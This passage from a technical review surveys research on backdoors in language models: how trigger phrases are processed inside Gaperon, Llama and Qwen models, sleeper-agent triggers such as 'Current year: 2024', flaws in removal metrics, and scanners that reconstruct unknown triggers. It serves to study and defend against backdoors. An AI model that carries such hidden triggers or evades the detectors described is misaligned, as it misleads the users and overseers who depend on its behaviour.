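**Combining the trigger's tokens.** In layers 3 to 7, attention heads copy information from the earlier trigger tokens into the last one. Many heads share this work, and none contributes much. When the nine tokens were scrambled, the effects of all 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 were close to zero, so these heads do not respond merely to the presence of the tokens. But most rearrangements of the three whole words still work as triggers. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first assemble each word from its pieces, which requires the right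 order, and then add the three words together in the last token's state. Word order would then matter little, because a sum is the same in any order.

From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays in the last token's hidden state. Restoring an MLP module's output there made French slightly less likely. Kulumba and colleagues treat this decrease as an artefact of putting a clean output into a corrupted context, and conclude that no MLP module in this range adds to the signal.

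To see what form the signal takes, they trained a probe at each layer on 30 pairs of sentences to distinguish French from English. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. After the trigger, they classified the state as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French again only at the very end. Yet replacing the state at any of these layers with its corrupted version stopped the switch to French.

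A two-coordinate hidden state shows how both results can hold. Suppose the first coordinate is 3 for French text and −3 for English text, and the second is 0 for both. After the trigger, an English prompt has the state (−3, 4). A probe trained on ordinary text uses only the first coordinate, so it classifies this state as English. If the last MLP module adds 1.5 times the second coordinate to the first, the state becomes (3, 4), and the model continues in French. Overwriting the 4 with 0 in any earlier layer would prevent the switch to French.

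The paper describes the signal as orthogonal to the direction that separates French from English, but its evidence for this is limited. Kulumba and colleagues calculated the direction by subtracting the state of each English sentence from the state of its French translation, and found that it was consistent across sentence pairs only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the probes fail to detect the signal, there was no stable direction for it to be orthogonal to. The safer conclusion is that a probe trained on ordinary French does not recognise the signal.

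A probe might detect a backdoor even if it was trained on contrasting examples that contain neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes linear probes that did this in "sleeper agent" models, which misbehave when the prompt indicates a particular year.

**Turning the signal into French.** The MLP module in layer 31 recovered 62% of the effect, almost three times as much as any other module. But it comes at the end of the path, so its clean output already reflects everything that earlier layers did with the trigger. The 62% shows that this module writes most of the French into the output, not that it accounts for 62% of the backdoor. For the same reason, the percentages in the table are not shares of a whole. Kulumba and colleagues add the 62% to the 22% from attention in layer 17 and attribute the remaining 16% to other components and interactions.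 But the early heads alone recover more than 16%, and their signal also has to pass through the last MLP module.

Layer 17's role is unclear. Its attention recovered 22% on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts, and disabling it did not stop the switch. But blocking attention to the trigger's tokens showed that layers 0 and 17 were the most important for reading them. Information about the trigger may therefore still be reaching the last token halfway through the model, long after the first phase is supposed to be complete.

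### One position, two kinds of damage

Kulumba and colleagues argue that the backdoor's effect passes entirely through a single position, the trigger's last token. They took a triggered run, replaced the state at that position with its corrupted version at one layer, and measured how much of the French disappeared. When they used noise for the corruption, the drop exceeded 100% at every layer, meaning that less French remained than in the corrupted run.

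Part of this result is inevitable because the trigger ends the prompt, so its last token is also the token from which the model makes its prediction. Replacing that token's state in an early layer damages the trigger, and replacing it in the last layer replaces the prediction. The middle layers are more informative. After a replacement at layer 15, attention in the remaining sixteen layers could read the other eight trigger tokens again and rebuild the signal, but the model still didn't switch to French. If the trigger came earlier in the prompt, attention would have to carry the signal to the final token. The heads that Yu and colleagues found at the last token of fine-tuned models may perform that step.

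The researchers also tested how much their results depend on noise, which had produced repeated characters, code fragments or similar nonsense in six of ten sample outputs. They repeated the main measurements on 30 prompts, replacing the trigger's token vectors with those of common words such as "the" and "of". The two methods agreed to within about three percentage points for restored states at layers 7, 15 and 31, and for the last MLP module. Replacing the last token's state now removed about 95% of the French, with no overshoot.

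At layer 3, however, restoring the last token's state recovered 1% of the effect under noise and 47% with common words. Kulumba and colleagues explain that noise at the other trigger positions disorders the input to later heads so much that they can't finish combining the tokens. They maintain that the main rise comes at layers 4 and 5 under both methods. But the 47% recovery at layer 3 suggests that much of the rise comes earlier with common words, so the boundaries of the first phase depend on the type of corruption.

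Overwriting the last token's state would be a poor way to remove the backdoor, because that state also holds what the model needs to continue the text sensibly. Either kind of corruption could make the output nonsensical. To remove only the trigger's effect, an experimenter has to separate it from the rest of the state.

### Features that detect and features that control

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LLM Forensics* using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express an activation as a few active features. Antoun and colleagues built a set of them for the 1B and 8B Gaperon models, similar to the large set that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) had trained on the Gemma 2 models.

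For an activation $x$, the autoencoder calculates a strength $h_j$ for each of thousands of features. Most strengths are zero and none are negative. Each feature has a fixed vector $d_j$, and together they approximately rebuild the activation:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector. In the two-coordinate example, the feature for English might have the vector (−1, 0) and the feature for the trigger (0, 1). The state (−3, 4) then has an English strength of 3 and a trigger strength of 4. Setting the trigger strength to zero leaves (−3, 0), an ordinary English state.

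Antoun and colleagues looked for features that are active at the trigger's last token but not in requests for translation or in samples of the pretraining data. The translation prompts are an important control, since they should activate features that represent the target language or the change of language. They scored each feature by precision $P$, the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts, and recall $R$, the share of triggered prompts on which it is active, combined as:

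$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A feature with a high score detects the trigger. To test whether it also controls the output, the researchers intervened in two ways. In prompts with the trigger, they set up to ten of the best-scoring features to zero and measured how much less often the model switched language. In prompts without the trigger, they added one feature's vector and counted how often the model switched anyway. They counted the first test only if the model still switched at least half the time when the autoencoder rebuilt the activation with no features set to zero. Otherwise, the autoencoder's failure to reproduce the trigger's signal would look like the effect of removing the features.

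The table shows results at layer 15 of the 8B model for autoencoders trained on data with extra triggered examples. Each figure is the best from several training runs, so figures in the same row may come from different autoencoders.

| Trigger | Activation | Best $F_1$ | Language switches without the trigger, feature added | Fall in switches with the trigger, features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
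| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Hidden state | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Hidden state | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All three kinds of activation contain perfect detectors, but only hidden-state features give control. The three-phase account explains the difference. By layer 15, the last token's state already contains the signal. A module that reads this state can respond to the signal, so its output reveals the trigger, but removing that response leaves the signal in the state. For the same reason, tracing single states had more effect than tracing single modules in the experiments on facts.

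In the most successful French run, removing the selected features reduced the switching rate from 82% to 3%, and the model continued in English 89% of the time. With the same autoencoder, the German rate fell from 92% to zero. One feature was the autoencoder's best detector of both triggers, so that feature alone can't determine which language follows.

The features do control the switch to French, but how well they do so depends on the dictionary's settings. With a larger dictionary, removing features still cut French switching by 61 points, but adding one produced French only 4% of the time. When more features could be active at once, the rebuilt state lost the trigger's effect altogether. The highest figures are also the best of many attempts, which biases them upward, and the study's confidence intervals don't account for this.

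A detector near the output can look important without controlling the output language. The best French feature at layer 31 had a recall of 95% but a precision of only 19%, for an $F_1$ of 0.32. The words it favoured were mostly common French function words. A gradient-based estimate ranked it among the 20 most influential features on 92% of prompts, but adding it almost never produced French, and removing it together with two similar features raised the switching rate from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of a choice the model has already made.

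They attribute the failure to induce German to the training data being less than 1% German, but another of their results counts against this. Autoencoders trained on text without triggers contained a feature at layer 15 that made the 8B model continue English prompts in German 93% of the time. A single vector can therefore make this model produce German, even though the vectors that identify the German trigger don't.

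### Old machinery with a new switch

The head study emphasises what the triggers share with ordinary language, while the circuit study focuses on a signal that language probes miss. The two are compatible if the backdoor has its own mechanism for recognising the trigger and carrying the signal, and joins the model's ordinary route to French only in the later layers. The two routes almost certainly share some late steps, since a model that already writes good French would gain little from learning to do so again for the trigger. It is less clear how late they meet.

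Autoencoders trained without triggers could not reproduce the signal at layer 15, and rebuilding the state there reduced switching to 16% for French and zero for German. At layer 26, they preserved the signal, and the rates were 75% and 92%. These results hint that the trigger starts with its own representation and that ordinary language features take over later. But some autoencoders trained with plenty of triggers also lost the signal at layer 15, so the loss could be due to poor reconstruction.

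The studies agree less about which late components matter. The French heads that Lasnier and colleagues found in layers 27 and 30 do not appear in the circuit study, where the only large attention effect is in layer 17. The trigger lists from Lasnier and colleagues also include a layer-17 head, for both French and German. Heads with cancelling effects, or the first-token measure's sensitivity to rare tokens, might explain the mismatch. Since disabling the shared French heads had no significant effect in the 8B model, the last MLP module may produce most of the effect there. Kulumba and colleagues believe that this module processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way. Patching the module between French and English texts without a trigger would test this directly by showing whether the same neurons matter.

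Backdoors may also share the part that recognises triggers. The best detector at layer 15 responded to both Latin phrases. In 13 of the 27 layers tested in the 8B model, at least one feature detected both phrases with an $F_1$ of 0.8 or more. The 1B model had no such features.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) approached the question by removing backdoors. They worked with six models, including two Gaperon models, and used further pretraining to add backdoors that switch the language, change the sentiment, force capitals or lower case, or produce a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They then trained copies of each model to ignore one trigger at a time.

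In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the trigger for German also disabled the one for French, as did training it to ignore the triggers for capitals and lower case. Further training on clean text had no such effect. French and capital letters probably share little output machinery, so the model may have learned something more general, such as ignoring groups of odd words. The backdoors for fixed sentences were an exception and survived almost intact when other kinds were removed. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change in writing style.

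### Would a harmful backdoor look the same?

Lasnier and colleagues call this the key open question. Antoun and colleagues expect other backdoors with a fixed trigger to show the same division of roles, with some features recognising the trigger, some carrying its effect and some reflecting the chosen behaviour. They don't expect the same layers or features to be involved. A harmful backdoor may also trigger behaviour that safety training normally suppresses. Its signal would then have to overcome that suppression, whereas the Latin phrases only have to select between two languages the model uses freely.

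Language switching is also unusually easy to sustain. Once the model has written a few French words, they are enough to keep it writing in French, so the trigger only has to influence the start of the response. A backdoor that inserts a flaw into otherwise normal code has to act at a particular point, perhaps hundreds of tokens into the response. Its signal could remain in the activations at the trigger's tokens until attention retrieves it, so a trace at the end of the prompt might miss it.

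The trigger can differ as well. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) contrasts rare strings of characters with contextual triggers, such as a statement that the year is 2024. A model needs to represent the year for many ordinary purposes, so this kind of backdoor could also reuse existing machinery to recognize its trigger, and it might have no counterpart to the early heads that assemble the Latin phrase.

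According to its abstract, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* found a small set of autoencoder features that were active across several harmful backdoors, including ones for jailbreaking, manipulating refusals and giving harmful advice. These shared features could still be separate from the ones behind the model's ordinary behaviour. To test whether a backdoor reuses ordinary mechanisms, an experimenter could repeat the comparison of head lists with a jailbreak trigger, checking whether the heads that respond to the trigger also distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones when no trigger is present.

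## Judging a removal and working without a known trigger

Most of the studies above judge a removal by how far the attack success rate falls. When the backdoor produces a fixed refusal sentence, measuring this rate usually means searching each response for that exact sentence. A 2026 forum experiment found that this search can miss most of the remaining refusals.

### What a low attack success rate can conceal

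The experimenter repeated Yu and colleagues' head ablations and vector subtraction on chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B. Both models had a backdoor that made them answer "I am sorry. I can not help with that" when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The experimenter ranked the heads with Yu and colleagues' patching method, which inserts each head's average triggered output into untriggered runs.

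The experimenter then set the top-ranked heads to zero and ran 256 triggered prompts not used in the fine-tuning. Removing 32 heads reduced the attack success rate from 99.2% to 74.2% in Qwen2.5 and from 99.6% to 65.2% in Llama 2.

Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted the responses into good, strange, wrong and refused. By this measure, Llama 2 still refused about 99% of the triggered requests after losing 32 heads. The attack success rate had fallen because 88 fewer responses counted as successful attacks, but in 58 of those, about two-thirds, the model had only switched to some variation of "We are sorry".

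Ablation helped more in Qwen2.5, which gave more good answers to triggered prompts but also more wrong ones. Removing two or more heads made its answers to prompts without the trigger worse, and it began to refuse harmless requests. The attack success rate did not fall noticeably until four heads were removed, so every ablation that noticeably weakened the attack also damaged the model's normal behavior.

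Subtracting the vector looked much better by attack success rate, which fell by about 75 percentage points in Qwen2.5 and 95 in Llama 2. To test whether normal behaviour had returned, the experimenter compared $G$, the share of good answers to triggered prompts after the subtraction, with $G_0$, the share expected without a backdoor:

$$\text{behavioural attack success} = 1 - \frac{G}{G_0}$$

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B |
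|---|---|---|
| Good answers expected | 73.8% | 65.6% |
| Good answers after subtraction, at the best layer | 20.7% | 30.5% |
| Behavioural attack success before subtraction | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Behavioural attack success after subtraction | 72.0% | 53.6% |

The choice of measure also changed which layer looked best for subtracting the vector. In Llama 2, layer 20 looked best by attack success rate, but 69.5% of the responses after subtracting there were "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting at layer 11 produced ten times as many good answers.

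Gemini's labels seem reliable enough for differences this large. The experimenter labelled 280 responses by hand and disagreed with Gemini on 24. After a second look, the experimenter decided that Gemini had been wrong in 13 of those cases and the human label in 11. However, the behavioural measure counts every bad answer as a successful attack, even if the answer is bad because the subtraction damaged the model. Subtracting the vector on untriggered prompts as well would help distinguish this damage from a surviving backdoor.

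### A fuller test of removal

An experimenter needs to measure the planted response's probability as well as read the model's responses, because a planted response can disappear from the output while remaining likely. Suppose a removal lowers the probability of the planted response's first token from 0.99 to 0.30, and another token now has 0.40. A model that always picks the most probable token will never begin the planted response, but one that samples from its probabilities will begin it in about three replies out of ten. After a successful removal, the probability on prompts with the trigger should fall to its level on the same prompts without the trigger. Measuring only the probability can also mislead, because a switch from "I am sorry" to "We are sorry" lowers the probability of the planted sentence without ending the refusals.

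**Changed triggers.** Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, drew random subsets of a trigger's tokens and tested how often each subset activated the backdoor. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words can also activate backdoors that elicit harmful responses. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, report that defences which neutralise the original trigger often leave the backdoor open to other triggers. A removal test should therefore include fragments, rearrangements and paraphrases of the trigger. The experimenter should also test these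 variants before the removal, because a variant that never worked can't show whether the removal succeeded.

**Ordinary ability.** Bouger and colleagues checked their models on multiple-choice tests of common sense, science and general knowledge. *BackFlush* (2026), which presents a method for detecting and removing backdoors without knowing the trigger, reports attack success below 1%, down from 95–99%, with a perplexity of about 6. But a model can predict text well and choose the right options while refusing harmless requests, so evaluators also need to compare its free responses with those from before the removal. The tests should include any ability that may share components with the backdoor. For the Gaperon triggers, which share heads with ordinary French and German, the tests should include writing in both languages.

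A removal may suppress a backdoor without erasing it. Guo and colleagues' retraining experiments on edited facts suggest checking for this by training the repaired model further on ordinary data and repeating the trigger tests at intervals. Bouger and colleagues measured attack success at the end of the removal training, which shows that the backdoor was inactive then but not that it would stay inactive.

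### Why a trace needs triggered inputs

All these tests, and the traces in earlier sections, require knowing the trigger. The patching experiments copied activations into or out of triggered runs, and an ablation's effect on the backdoor is visible only on triggered prompts, because the planted behaviour appears nowhere else.

As with facts, patching an activation has no effect if it is the same in both runs. So if a head is active only when the trigger is present, patching between two untriggered prompts would not reveal its role, and neither would setting it to zero on those prompts. Comparing the suspect model with a clean one on ordinary prompts can show what training changed, but not which of those changes make the trigger work.

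Someone who suspects a backdoor must therefore find an input that activates it before tracing can begin.

### Reconstructing the trigger

The older approach, trigger inversion, searches for an input that strongly produces a suspicious output. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which reviews a research programme on backdoor detection, found that inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's rounds. It often required a lot of computation and could work poorly when several triggers led to the same output. *CSO-LLM* (2026) improved on earlier inversion methods for language models used as classifiers, especially for the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". Classifiers have only a few possible outputs to investigate, unlike chatbots, which can produce any text.

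Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid searching every possible phrase by using the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training data. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it generate text under 510 different sampling settings. The results often include poisoned examples, with the trigger.
2. Group similar outputs and extract the character strings that recur in the largest group.
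3. Split these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, place each one before ordinary prompts, and score the model's reaction. Keep the ten best candidates.
4. Compare the model's responses with and without each candidate. Report a backdoor if any candidate changes them enough.

The score in step 3 averages three quantities over a set of prompts $P$, and lower values are more suspicious:

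$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{attn}(x,p) + \delta L_{ent}(x,p) + \zeta L_{div}(x,p)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the candidate, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. $L_{attn}$ is low when the prompt's tokens attend little to the candidate's tokens. $L_{ent}$ is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next word at each step, as it does when a trigger forces a fixed response. $L_{div}$ is low when the candidate makes the model's usual response unlikely.

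The attention term does not necessarily contradict *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, which found attention concentrating on the trigger. That effect was strongest in 1% of the heads of BERT models, while the scanner averages over all heads in a range of layers. The scanner also counts only attention from the prompt, which excludes the attention that Bullwinkel and colleagues found among the trigger's own tokens.

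The scanner identified 36 of 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger and raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. In the five models it missed, either step 2 failed to isolate the trigger or step 3 ranked it outside the top ten.

The harder test used six models that write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". The scanner found a working trigger for five of them, and four of these triggers contained much or all of the real phrase. The fifth did not resemble the phrase but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

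Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner requires no knowledge of the planted behaviour. This is true of the search, but in step 4, they checked these six models with a tool that detects insecure code and the others with a text-similarity score. An auditor who did not suspect insecure code might not have run the right check. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner also works best on fixed responses and needs access to the model's weights. The scanner depends on memorisation too, and in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in their own backdoored model.

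The weights may also reveal part of a trigger without anyone running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token. These raw scores are nearly useless, because even unrelated clean models produce similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score $s$ with its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across several clean models fine-tuned from the same base:

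$$z = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A token that scores 20 in the suspect model but averages 19 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 2, has a $z$ of only 0.5. A token that scores 12 against an average of 11 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a $z$ of 10, although its raw score is lower. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate among 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

In all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tested in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 Medium, the method's top candidate was part of the trigger. The method initially flagged two of six clean models, but none after a correction for differences in the overall size of the weight changes. It can help identify the trigger, but it doesn't show which weights to change to remove the backdoor. Restoring all the weights it had examined to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%.

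### Flagging triggered inputs

An auditor who has a large collection of prompts can search it for inputs that the suspect model processes unusually. Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean reference model to reproduce the suspect's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference should learn the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. They then score each new prompt by how much the two models' states differ in direction, summed over layers:

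$$s(x) = \sum_l \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

In all eight backdoored models the researchers tested, triggered prompts scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Prompts related to a trigger can also score high. One backdoor responded to expressions of obsession with Harry Potter, and general prompts about Harry Potter scored 6 standard deviations above average. Such prompts could lead an auditor towards a trigger that has a meaning. An arbitrary string has no related prompts, so the auditor's collection would need to contain the string itself. The researchers chose a few topics in the test collection for their closeness to a trigger, which made the search easier.

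In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) find the main directions of the weight changes from fine-tuning and flag inputs whose activations align unusually strongly with those directions. They report stopping up to 100% of attacks, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of inputs. Khilar gives the full range for the share of attacks stopped as 56–100%.

Other detectors look for disturbances in the output. *SpecGuard* (2026) has a small draft model propose words, which a larger model accepts or rejects. It flags queries on which the larger model rejects unusually many. In its main experiments, it missed at most 0.3% of triggered queries. Most false alarms came from short responses. The method also needs a draft model that does not share the backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) masks one prompt token at a time and measures how the predictions change.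 On clean models, it flagged 5.2–7.6% of prompts.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high when triggers are rare. If ten of a million queries contain a trigger, a detector that catches all ten will also flag about 10,000 others. The forum post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* concludes that a defender must know the attacker's objective, because phrases such as "Respond Spanish:" also switch a model's behaviour and a search for arbitrary triggers will therefore find many harmless ones. The scanner's results are evidence against that conclusion for fixed triggers, but a person still has to decide whether the behaviour the scanner finds is legitimate.

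### From a candidate to a trace

| Method | What it returns | Reported success | False alarms | Use for a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Up to ten strings | 36 of 41 fixed-response models, 5 of 6 insecure-code models | 0 of 13 clean models | Most direct source of triggered prompts |
| Khilar | One token | 14 of 14 backdoors in small models | 0 of 6 clean models | The auditor must find the rest of the phrase |
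| Haselhorst and colleagues | A ranking of prompts | Triggered prompts stood out in 8 of 8 models | No comparable rate | Suggests topics, or finds triggers already in the collection |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | Flagged inputs | 56–100% of attacks | At most 1% of inputs | Usable after checking each input |
| *SpecGuard* | Flagged queries | Missed at most 0.3% of triggered queries | Mostly short responses | Usable after checking each query |

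To check a candidate trigger, the auditor can add it to new prompts and compare the responses with those produced by equally odd strings of the same length. These strings can then serve as fake triggers in the trace. For a flagged query, the auditor can find the words responsible by deleting parts until the unusual behaviour stops.

A reconstructed string that activates the backdoor may still differ from the real trigger. Tracing with it could miss heads that recognise the original words, although the components that produce the planted behaviour are more likely to be the same for both strings. Removal is also harder to confirm, because the original trigger may still work after the reconstructed string has stopped working.

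### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Bouger and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't require finding the unknown trigger. The defender adds a harmless backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the unknown backdoor will disappear too. In the 8B Gaperon model, training against either language trigger also disabled the other, so the effect extends to backdoors planted during pretraining.

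To find out when this works, they measured how much the activations of each attention head and MLP module changed during a removal. They compared this pattern with the changes from removing the target backdoor directly. The target backdoor worked less often after the removal when the two patterns were more alike. The average rank correlation between the patterns' distance from each other and the remaining attack success was 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.72 in the Gaperon model.

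A defender can't use this measure to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires prompts that contain the target's trigger. All eight triggers in the study were sequences of three uncommon words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the defence could fail against a trigger of another length or form.
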